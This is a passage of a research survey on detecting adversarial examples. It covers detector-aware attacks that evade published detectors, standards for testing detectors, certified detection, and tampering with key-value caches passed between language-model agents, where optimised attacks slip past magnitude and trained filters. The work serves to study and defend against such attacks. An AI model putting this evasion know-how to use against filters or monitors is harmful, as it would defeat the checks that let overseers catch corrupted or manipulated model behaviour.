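Defenders can reply that few real attackers have the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner tested whether an attacker needs them by providing a substitute detector trained in the same way on different data.

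Against the density detector on MNIST, the attacker had 5% of the training images and the defender had the other 95%, and the attack still worked with the same distortion as before. Against dropout, attacks computed on the substitute model fooled the real system 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion. Against the detector network that reads an inner layer, an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector succeeded 84% of the time, and 98% of the time with 28% more distortion.

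Hiding the parameters therefore makes the attack only slightly harder. Hiding the detector's existence helps much more, since dropout variance caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. But a defender can't count on keeping that secret for long, and by Kerckhoffs' principle shouldn't try to.

An attacker's limited knowledge of the network may protect better against representation matching. On average, 54% of the images that Sabour and colleagues made for one network also misled another, but the second network usually didn't give them the guide's class. The images' encodings probably didn't match the guide's in the second network, so a detector that inspects those encodings might still find them unusual.

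### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A detector may also seem to resist attackers who know about it because the attack was poor, as happened in the first attempt on dropout. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe a general cause, which they call perturbation waste. If the attack puts too much weight on the detector term, the search produces an input that easily passes the detector but that the model still answers correctly. If it puts too little, the model gives a confident wrong answer, but the detector flags the input. Either way, the attacker has used part of the allowed change on a condition that was already met. The right weight may also change during the search.

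Their attack avoids the weighted sum. At each step it works only on the condition that is not yet met, and one version also chooses its steps so that they disturb the other condition as little as possible. They tried it on four published detectors that nobody had broken:

- The honeypot defence trains hidden weaknesses into the model to attract attacks, and flags encodings that resemble them.
- Dense layer analysis trains a second classifier on the hidden layers.
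- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the model's prediction with that of a second model, which first transforms the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

An attack succeeded if the model assigned the image to a wrong class chosen at random beforehand and the detector accepted the image. The table compares the highest success rate in each detector's original evaluation with the success rate of the better of the two new attacks. The limits on perturbation size are measured in the L-infinity norm.

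| Detector | Original evaluation | New attack, 2.6/255, 5% false alarms | New attack, 2.6/255, 50% false alarms | New attack, 8/255, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% |

The altered images fooled the honeypot defence and dense layer analysis, as the designers of each confirmed. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original classifier.

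The new attack often succeeded even when the detector was set to reject half of all clean images, a setting too strict for practical use. Most of the attack's failures occurred at the smaller perturbation limit. A tight limit makes each change harder to detect, as the Gaussian calculations showed, but it also leaves an attacker who knows about the detector less room to attack the model while evading detection.

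### What a convincing test includes

These failures explain most of the standards that researchers now apply. Carlini and Wagner recommend the following:

- Use strong attacks, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The network that reads an inner layer caught 99% of simple attacks. Against their own attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.
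- Show that a detector-aware attack fails. The attack should follow the detector's actual decision rule, and the choice of quantity to minimise matters a great deal, as the two attacks on dropout demonstrate.
- Report detection and false alarm rates together, including the detection rate at 1% false alarms. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the detector misses many attacks but never raises a false alarm, or that it flags a large share of clean images.
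- Test on more than MNIST. One detector worked there because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always black, and attacks made them slightly lighter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.
- Publish the code. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so the two researchers had to rebuild them.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) add that testers should confirm every altered input stays within the stated limit and report how often the attack changes the model's answer, because otherwise a weak attack can make a detector look strong. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying even their own attack to a new detector without adapting it.

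An evaluation that meets all these standards still gives only a lower bound on what attackers can do. A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a detector that withstands every attack tried may still fail against a better one.

### How the detectors of 2025 and 2026 compare

Published tests of some recent detectors, such as AEGIS, used only attackers who did not know about the detector. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports that a separate detector network cut the share of successful attacks from around 70% to between 5% and 8%. But the attacks came from other training runs, so the result measures protection against attacks that transfer from one model to another.

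Detector-aware tests have become more common, but they vary in strength. Zhou and colleagues, for example, gave the classifier's error and USAD's statistic fixed weights in their attack, which can waste some of the perturbation. The final evaluation of *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, also includes attacks on the classifier and detector together.

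*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, which representation matching can leave. The detector flagged 64% to 73% of the altered inputs in a detector-aware attack on three classifiers trained on attacked images.

The overall detection rate can overstate the protection, because some of the flagged inputs hadn't fooled the classifier. On the most robust of the three classifiers, the attack produced wrong answers for 44% of inputs, and for 17% of inputs the answer was wrong and the detector missed the attack. The detector therefore caught about 62% of the successful attacks there, compared with 73% of all altered inputs. That is still much better than the four detectors in the table above, but it comes from one evaluation, and those detectors had also looked strong in their own evaluations.

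*VectorSmuggle* (2026) provides the clearest recent test on encodings themselves. It studies attackers who can write directly to stored embeddings, the encodings that search systems keep of documents, and who hide data in them. When the researchers added random noise with an L2 size of 0.5, a standard outlier detector separated altered from clean encodings perfectly (AUC 1). When they instead optimised a change of up to the same size against that detector, its AUC fell to zero, and so did the AUC of another detector they had not targeted. The altered encodings still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the originals.

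The detector's AUC was zero, meaning it rated every altered encoding as more ordinary than every clean one. A reversed detector, which would flag encodings that look unusually ordinary, would be as easy to evade as one that flags high confidence. *VectorSmuggle* concludes that statistical detection is not a lasting defence, even if attackers can't query the detector, and proposes cryptographic checks on where an encoding came from.

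Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran the most systematic of these recent comparisons. They attacked several detectors, each through its own score, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and counted only images that reached the intended wrong class. The energy score combines all the classifier's raw outputs into one number. The verifier is their own detector, a second network trained on detector-aware attacks. It flags an image if it gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. The table gives the share of successful attacks that escaped each detector at a false alarm rate of about 5%. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten categories.

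| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Energy | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Logistic regression on hidden layers | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, Carlini–Wagner attack under L2 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The confidence scores and the latent scores failed almost equally. The Mahalanobis detector used here was simpler than Lee and colleagues' design because it ignored correlations between elements, but nothing in these results suggests that the full version would have withstood the attack.

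The verifier did much better against the L-infinity attacks, including two procedures it had not been trained on, but it still missed more than half of the attacks. The evaluation meets most of the standards above. Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked the limits, reported attack success rates of at least 96%, published their code and used three datasets.

The researchers treat the poor results under L2 as a limit on how well the verifier generalises to other kinds of perturbation. The size of the budget may matter as much as the norm. On the small images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 1.7, so the L2 limit of 3.0 allowed considerably larger changes. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, so the same L-infinity limit allows an L2 size of up to 5.2. If the researchers kept that resolution, the L2 attacker had the smaller budget on STL-10, the only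 dataset where the verifier caught most of the L2 attacks.

Nearly all of the verifier's advantage comes from its training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left the detector-aware attacks out of the training on CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that escaped rose from 54% to 99.8%.

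## Can training or proof guarantee detection within a norm bound?

Proof can guarantee detection within a norm bound, but on small colour photographs the systems with this guarantee label fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Training on attacks gives no guarantee, though it can make a detector harder to evade. Progress may have been slow because, as Florian Tramèr proved, detecting attacks of a given size is about as hard as classifying correctly under attacks of half that size.

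### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. The classifier is robust on an image at size ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. A classifier that rejects everything does not meet this definition.

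From any such detector, one can construct an ordinary classifier that always gives an answer:

1. Run the detector on the input x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

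This classifier is robust to every change of size up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The classifier searches for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, and the search always succeeds because the detector accepts x. Any input it finds is within ε of x, and the detector never accepts a misclassified input that close to x, so the classifier's answer is correct.

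For example, let ε be 8 and let the images lie along a line, with a clean picture of a cat at 0. The detector accepts everything between −1 and 1 as a cat and rejects everything else between −8 and 8. If the attacker moves the picture to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and finds only cats. If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and may find a dog at 9.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including L1, L2 and L-infinity. It should also apply to encodings that an attacker alters in transit, because it doesn't depend on x being an image.

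A second theorem shows the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector for size ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so if the detector accepts both, they must have the same label. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

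### Why inefficiency leaves a gap

The search in step 2 is usually intractable. When the detector is a neural network, finding an accepted input nearby is a hard optimisation problem, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. A good detector could therefore exist even if every classifier fast enough to use were much less robust.

Tramèr doubts that this possibility explains the strong results reported for detectors. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. For one artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness requires extra data regardless of computing power. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, can reach 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10's attacked training images, and the errors occur on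 new images.

The argument is not conclusive. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which computation is the obstacle to robust classification, and the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector for those tasks. The argument is better used as a plausibility check on claims about detectors.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, estimating robust accuracy for each as one minus the sum of the classification error, the false alarm rate and the miss rate. For 12 of them, the result implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. The table lists three detectors discussed earlier.

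| Detector | Dataset and attack size | Implied accuracy at half the size | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout variance | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

The implied figures are so high mainly because Tramèr treats the 14 papers' results as worst-case estimates, although most of the papers tested only fixed attacks.

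Anyone repeating the check today should use newer classifiers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The best is 71% accurate under L-infinity attacks of 8/255. A detector would have to exceed 71% at 16/255 to imply a more robust classifier than that.

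Vashagh and Razavi-Far make no such claim for their 2026 verifier. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, more than half of the attacks got past it, so its robust accuracy was at most about 45%. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 79% accurate at 4/255, so the second theorem implies that it could in principle be converted into a much better detector.

### Training a network to be unsure about attacks

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct label throughout the region the training attacks cover. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that a network can't sensibly extend this confidence beyond that region, where it may meet images of other classes. They instead train it to become less confident as the perturbation δ grows, so that a confidence threshold can reject attacks.

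For K classes, the training target for an attacked image is

λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰.

With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 when the perturbation is a tenth of the limit, and 0.10, or complete uncertainty, by about half the limit. Half the images in each training batch are clean, and the rest are altered to maximise confidence in a wrong class.

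Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images. They ran seven kinds of attack, many of which directly maximised confidence in a wrong class, and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table gives the error rate on inputs that pass the threshold. Training used only L-infinity attacks of size 0.03.

| Method | SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 | SVHN, L2 of 2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2 |
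|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56% | 99% | 63% | 94% | 98% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 39% | 29% | 68% | 92% | 52% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 73% | 78% | 94% | 95% | 91% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 91% | 92% | 99% | 99% | 71% |

The method's main advantage was against attacks under norms not used in training. It did no better than ordinary adversarial training against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, and both failed when those attacks were twice as large. However, it reduced accuracy less. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images without rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for an ordinary network.

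Even these error rates may be too low. On SVHN, the strongest single attack caused an error rate of 24%, but combining all the attacks and their restarts raised it to 39%. For ordinary adversarial training, the corresponding figures were 52% and 56%. When different attacks succeed on different images, a better search will often find more errors.

One of the MNIST results also looks doubtful by Tramèr's check. The error under L2 attacks of size 3 was only 0.3%, which would imply an almost perfect classifier at size 1.5. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 72% accuracy at size 2.1. Because the sizes differ, the comparison is only a reason to test the result with stronger attacks.

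### Checking neighbours in a trained latent space

In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) combined adversarial training with a version of Papernot and McDaniel's nearest-neighbour check. They trained small encoders to turn the output of early layers into vectors of 10 numbers for MNIST or 100 for SVHN, and searched for neighbours among these vectors instead of in the network's own layers. The encoders' training, which included attacked images, pulled encodings of the same class together and pushed different classes at least one unit apart.

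The detector flags an input if too many of its 10 nearest training encodings, counted across all the encoders, have a label other than the predicted one. It uses encoders on the first three layers for MNIST and the first two for SVHN, because those on later layers add little.

The neighbour count changes in jumps, so an attacker can't follow its gradient. Instead, Zizzo and colleagues' detector-aware attack first changed the predicted label, then moved the encodings towards the centre of the wrong class while trying to keep the label wrong. They tried several weights for the second goal and reported the strongest attack.

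The table gives the results under L-infinity limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for SVHN. "Correct or flagged" is the share of attacked images that the network still classified correctly or the detector caught. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset and attacker | Network alone correct | Correct or flagged | Share of the network's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaware | 91.2% | 97.6% | 72% |
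| MNIST, aware | 92.7% | 95.6% | 40% |
| SVHN, unaware | 22.6% | 79.7% | 74% |
| SVHN, aware | 28.9% | 51.3% | 32% |

False alarm rates were 2% on MNIST and 10% on SVHN. Against the detector-aware attacker, most of the protection on MNIST came from the adversarially trained network, and the detector caught only 40% of the remaining errors. That is hard to reconcile with the reported MNIST AUC of 0.982, so the reported AUCs, including 0.811 for SVHN, probably count correctly classified attacks as detections.

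A stronger attack might do better. This one used fixed weights for its two goals, which Bryniarski and colleagues later identified as a common weakness. It also aimed at the average encoding of a class, but an attack can fool the detector by reaching any point where most of the nearest neighbours have the wrong label.

### Does adversarial training protect uncertainty estimates?

Ledda and colleagues asked whether a network trained to keep its predicted label under attack also keeps its uncertainty stable. They defined the uncertainty span of an image as the difference between the highest and lowest predictive entropy that an attacker can produce within a given limit. If the span is small, an attacker can't easily make a doubtful prediction look certain or flood human reviewers with false alarms.

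Their theoretical argument concerns two classes. If the true probability of class A for some image is z, ordinary training is best served by predicting z. Suppose an attacker can shift the predicted probability by β in either direction. Setting the derivative of the adversarial training loss to zero then gives a different best prediction:

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best prediction is 0.74, which raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident, and an attacker who wants very low entropy must change the prediction more. Entropy is highest at the boundary between the classes, so a network that resists label changes also limits how far an attacker can raise the entropy.

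The argument about low entropy is the weaker of the two. Starting from higher entropy makes low entropy harder to reach, but doesn't set a lower bound on it. In the example, a shift of 0.2 raises the prediction from 0.74 to 0.94, which is more confident than the true probability justifies.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 RobustBench models on 8,000 images each, with L-infinity limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They set aside one CIFAR-10 model because their attack probably didn't work properly on it. For the others, the average entropy span ran from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30 in natural-log units, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. Attackers could therefore still move the entropy by 15% to 40% of its full range on average.

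Robust accuracy only roughly predicted the span. The CIFAR-10 model with the largest span had a robust accuracy of 64%, higher than several models with smaller spans. Lowering the entropy made four of the eight ImageNet models overconfident.

The study then mixed 800 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 categories with the 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and used entropy to detect the unfamiliar ones. Before the attack, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.84 for six models. When the attacker changed the unfamiliar images within the 8/255 limit to lower their entropy, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the models and to 0.35 for the other.

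In the journal version, published in October 2025, Ledda and colleagues added a test on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The average span was 0.25 for an adversarially trained network and 2.64 for an ordinary one, close to the maximum of 3.04. This strongly supports their claim, although the two networks also had different architectures.

The robust models in public collections each give a single fixed prediction, so the experiments cover only uncertainty from noise in the data and provide no evidence about measures of disagreement between models. The attack that lowered entropy also reinforced whatever label the network already predicted. An attacker trying to evade a detector needs both a wrong label and low uncertainty, but the uncertainty span doesn't measure whether the two occur together.

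### Proving that no attack gets through

A certificate is a proof that a network behaves correctly for every perturbation within a limit, including those from attacks not yet invented. Many certificates use interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of each neuron's possible values. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b, where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. Its value then lies between 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.6 = 0 and 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0.4 = 1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for each output.

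The ranges are valid but often too wide, because the method ignores how neurons vary together. For example, a later neuron that computes a − a always equals 0, but the method gives it a range from −0.2 to 0.2. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) gives an example in which rewriting a two-layer network as an equivalent three-layer network loosens the bounds. Researchers therefore usually train networks to have narrow ranges, which lowers accuracy.

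Any certified classifier can detect every successful attack within its norm bound by flagging each input it cannot certify. If an attacker moves x to x̂ within the bound and changes the label, then x is within the bound of x̂ and has a different label, so the proof must fail for x̂. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) gives this guarantee and notes that the method may also flag clean inputs.

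Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, instead built rejection into the training. They gave the classifier an extra "abstain" output and extended the interval calculation to it. The proof must show that, for every allowed perturbation, the classifier either chooses the correct class or abstains. The 2022 paper uses several abstain outputs, and the table gives its comparison of methods on CIFAR-10, converted from error rates. "Proved" is the share of images for which no L-infinity attack within the limit can produce an accepted wrong label.

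| Method | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Proved, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Proved, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain output | 49% | 32% | 31% | 22% |
| One abstain output | 44% | 36% | 34% | 32% |
| Several abstain outputs | 43% | 39% | 34% | 35% |
| Several, with a tighter proof | 43% | 42% | 34% | 37% |

Abstaining helps most at the larger limit, where it raises the proved share from 22% to as much as 37%. But accuracy falls far below that of ordinary networks, which classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

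At 16/255, the method with several abstain outputs has a proved share higher than its clean accuracy, probably because abstaining on a clean image counts as an error in clean accuracy but not in the proved share. Tramèr's definition requires a correct label for the clean image, so under it the proved share can't exceed the clean accuracy of 34%.

This is very close to what the theorems predict. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a proved accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector with one abstain output reached 37% and 32% at twice those perturbation sizes. Tramèr cautions that the match means less for certificates, because unlimited computation would clearly help to prove robustness, since one could check every possible perturbation.

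### Keeping unfamiliar images unfamiliar

A guarantee reduces accuracy much less if it only has to cover images from outside the known classes. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used interval bounds to calculate the highest confidence an attacker could produce near an unfamiliar image, then trained the network to keep that value low on a large collection of miscellaneous photographs. In one example, no L-infinity change of up to 0.01 to a picture of a chimpanzee could raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence in any class above 22.7%.

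The table gives AUCs for using confidence to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The worst possible AUC lies between the values in the last two columns, because one is the AUC under real attacks and the other is a proven lower bound.

| Familiar data and L-infinity limit | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clothing | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
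| MNIST, 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Accuracy on the familiar images was 98.7% on MNIST, 96.3% on SVHN and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks scored 99.4%, 95.5% and 90.1%, so the guarantee came with little or no loss of accuracy.

The guarantee's value depends on how different the two sets are. For house numbers against photographs of objects, detection is almost perfect and provably stays that way. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the proved minimum AUC is worse than guessing, although a leading uncertified method fell to 0.11 under attack. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a version that drops the guarantee for the hardest fifth of each training batch. Enforcing it for every image raised the proved minimum to 0.54 but lowered the AUC without an attack to 0.70.

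The guarantee doesn't cover attacks on familiar images. An attacker who alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a dog starts from an image on which the network is supposed to be confident.

### Limiting what an undetected shift can do

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, guarantee a limit on how much an attack can change a VAE's reconstruction, without detecting the attack. The limit depends on the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder, which cap how much each can amplify a change in its input. To set these constants, they adjust each layer's weights so that the layer can't lengthen any vector, then multiply its output by a fixed factor. For a three-layer network with a constant of 5, the factor is about 1.71 per layer.

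Suppose the decoder has constant a, the encoder's mean has constant b, and the encoder's noise has a fixed standard deviation vector σ. With probability greater than p, the reconstruction then moves by at most r for any change to the input with an L2 size below

(1/b) · √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²).

Barrett and colleagues use r = 8 and p = 0.5 in their MNIST experiments. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and both constants at 5, the formula gives 0.22, or about 2/255 per pixel if the change is spread evenly. With both constants at 10, it gives 0.05, or about 0.5/255.

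This is a weak guarantee, because r = 8 allows the reconstruction to change by 29% of the brightness range at a typical pixel. Tramèr notes that 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so a change of 8 may be enough to produce a different digit. The VAEs resisted actual attacks better than the formula guarantees. However, reconstruction quality suffered too much when the constants were below about 5, and the VAEs were no more robust than ordinary ones when the constants were above about 10.

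The decoder's constant also limits attacks on encodings in transit. A shift of length 0.5 can change the decoded image by at most 0.5a. When a is 5, this limit is 2.5, or 9% of the brightness range at a typical MNIST pixel. With standard Gaussian encodings, even the best detector misses most fixed shifts this short at a 5% false alarm rate. The decoder could therefore limit the effect of short shifts while a detector catches many of the long ones.

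However, Barrett and colleagues found that their constrained VAEs spread encodings much more widely than the prior. If clean encodings are ten times as spread out, an attacker can hide a shift ten times as long, so the limit on the change to the image is also ten times as large. Giving the KL term more weight in training reduced the spread.

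## Can tampering with a language model's hidden states be detected?

If an honest sender attaches an authentication code to the hidden states, the receiver can reliably detect later tampering. If an attacker controls the sender, the receiver has to judge the hidden states by their contents. The filters researchers have tried for this fail when the attacker keeps the altered values at a normal size. Language models can sometimes detect changes to their own hidden states, but researchers have mostly tested this with large changes in particular directions.

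### Agents that exchange caches

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. Attention, the step that lets a token use information from earlier ones, turns each hidden state into a key and a value. To generate the next token, the model scores a query against the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. The model stores the keys and values in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the cache holds about 74,000 numbers per token.

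Agents that run the same model can pass these caches to each other instead of writing messages. This recreates the face example, with one agent as the sender and another as the receiver.

Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, write that an attacker could reach a model's key-value cache in storage, where some systems keep caches for reuse, or in transit between trusted and untrusted hardware. While a model was explaining espresso extraction, they replaced part of its cache with one from a text about the life cycle of stars. The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, and only when they made the replacement in every layer. The inserted block consists of genuine keys and values, so a test for unnatural values might not detect it.

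*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies tampering between agents. Its system divides the evidence for a question among several agents called specialists. Each specialist sends a short written statement and its full cache to a coordinator, which gives the final answer. The cache covers the specialist's prompt and a few "latent thoughts", which are extra positions the specialist computes without producing text.

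The main tests used Qwen3-4B on 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark for reasoning with scattered information. The coordinator answered 22 questions exactly right when it received caches and 15 when it received only the written statements. That difference could be due to chance, but on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, another benchmark, it answered 45.0% exactly right with caches and 24.4% with only the statements. The caches therefore seem to carry useful information that the statements leave out. The caches averaged 279 megabytes per HiddenBench question.

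### Equal size, unequal damage

Brito and Baquero then altered the latent thoughts of one specialist per question. They also tested a magnitude filter, which compares the size of each specialist's keys with the median for the other specialists. The filter rejects at most one specialist, and only if the ratio exceeds 1.25. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers without the filter, and how many of the 65 altered caches the filter rejected.

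| Change to one specialist's latent thoughts | Exact match | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | – |
| Replaced with random values | 0.000 | 65 |
| Multiplied by 8 | 0.000 | 65 |
| Sign reversed | 0.354 | not reported |
| Random direction, normal size | 0.354 | 0 |
| Taken from a neighbouring question | 0.338 | 0 |
| Optimised by the attacker, normal size | 0.077 | 0 |

The filter detected all the crude tampering and rejected none of the 253 untampered caches. With the corrupted specialist removed, exact match recovered to 0.338 after random replacement and 0.385 after multiplication by 8. On HotPotQA, the filter rejected the corrupted specialist in all 7,405 cases for both kinds of tampering. But Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after the fact, and limiting the filter to one rejection assumes that the attacker controls only one specialist.

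Large keys probably do so much damage because a token's attention weight is proportional to e raised to its score. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 2, they receive 27% and 73% of the weight. Multiplying the second token's key by 8 raises its score to 16 and its weight to over 99.9999%. A few oversized keys can therefore take nearly all the weight from the rest of the cache. Reversing the sign of the key instead changes the score from 2 to −2 and reduces the token's weight to about 5%, so the token has little effect on the coordinator.

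The size of a change alone doesn't predict its damage. Reversing the sign of the latent thoughts kept their size exactly the same and altered only 2 of the 21 correct answers. The optimised latent thoughts also had a normal size, but they reduced the number of correct answers from 21 to 5.

### Filters that read the contents

The optimised attack also worked on 100 HotPotQA questions, where it reduced exact match from 0.470 to 0.160. The magnitude filter rejected none of the 100 malicious caches. This is expected of a filter that measures only size, so Brito and Baquero also tried filters that use more information. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best of their simple statistics caught 35% of malicious caches.

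A trained filter then scored how unusual each cache was and rejected at most one specialist. When the attacker didn't know about the filter, it raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 11 out of 65. When the attacker knew about it, the filter rejected none of the 65 malicious specialists, and the coordinator answered 6 questions correctly, compared with 7 when specialists were dropped at random at a matched rate. That one-answer difference is too small to be meaningful, but the filter provided no protection against the attacker who knew about it.

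Checking the written statements was no better. A verifier that read them rejected 51% of the specialists that deliberately argued for a wrong answer and 47% of the honest ones. It also couldn't detect corrupted latent thoughts, because the accompanying statement remained plausible.

These failures are worst cases in that the damaging attack required the coordinator's parameters and a separate calculation for each question. When Brito and Baquero reused a change computed for a neighbouring question, the coordinator still answered 16 of 65 questions correctly. A single change applied to every question did no measurable harm. The magnitude filter missed these changes too. An attacker with less access might still find a better method, since the study tried only a few.

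### An authentication code for the cache

Brito and Baquero's alternative doesn't judge whether a cache looks normal. It checks whether the coordinator received exactly what the specialist sent:

1. The specialist computes a digest of the cache, a short fingerprint that changes if any value in the cache changes.
2. It lists the digest together with its own identity, the session, the model, the dimensions of the cache and a fingerprint of its written statement.
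3. It computes a code from this list and a secret key, using a standard method called HMAC-SHA256.
4. The coordinator's side repeats the calculation and rejects the cache if the codes differ.

In a replay of stored records from earlier attacks, the check accepted all 774 honest payloads and rejected all 295 tampered ones. The records did not include the full caches, so the replay mostly tested whether the code handles identities and metadata correctly. Separate tests on actual tensors confirmed that it rejects a cache if a single value changes. The limit on detecting small shifts doesn't apply to such a code.

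The coordinator still has to answer the question after rejecting a cache. On HiddenBench, it gave 22 correct answers when the rejected specialist was left out and 12 when the specialist's written statement was used instead. On the 100 HotPotQA questions, the two policies gave 45 and 46 correct answers. But in a separate test, 10 of the coordinator's 21 correct answers had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong.

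The code can't help when the attacker controls the specialist, because the specialist then signs the malicious cache with a valid key. It also can't detect a specialist that lies. In the experiment with lying specialists, the coordinator gave the attacker's chosen answer to 27 of 65 questions. An exact code also rejects harmless changes, such as rounding the values to save memory.

### A watermark that survives tampering

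*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) proposes hiding a watermark in the numbers stored in the key-value cache. At each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 dimensions of the keys and of the values. The sender adds or subtracts a small constant at each selected place, in a pattern that looks random without the secret key. The receiver multiplies the cache by the same pattern of signs and averages the result. The original numbers mostly cancel, while the added constants all become positive and remain.

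Beheshti and Xu tested this on four agents that solved school mathematics problems together. Across 1,500 transfers, genuine caches scored 0.307 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.009 and a minimum of 0.291. With a wrong key, the score never exceeded 0.007. The watermark did not reduce the agents' accuracy, which was 92.4% with it and 92.0% without it.

The watermark is described as fragile, meaning that tampering should destroy it. A cache passes the check if its score is above 0.01. The table gives the average scores and the agents' accuracy after several changes. The DiffMean attack adds a fixed direction, much like the smile vector, to the cache.

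| Change to the cache | Watermark score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Noise in the values, strength 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Noise in keys and values, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% |
| DiffMean in keys and values, strength 1 | 0.306 | 86.8% |
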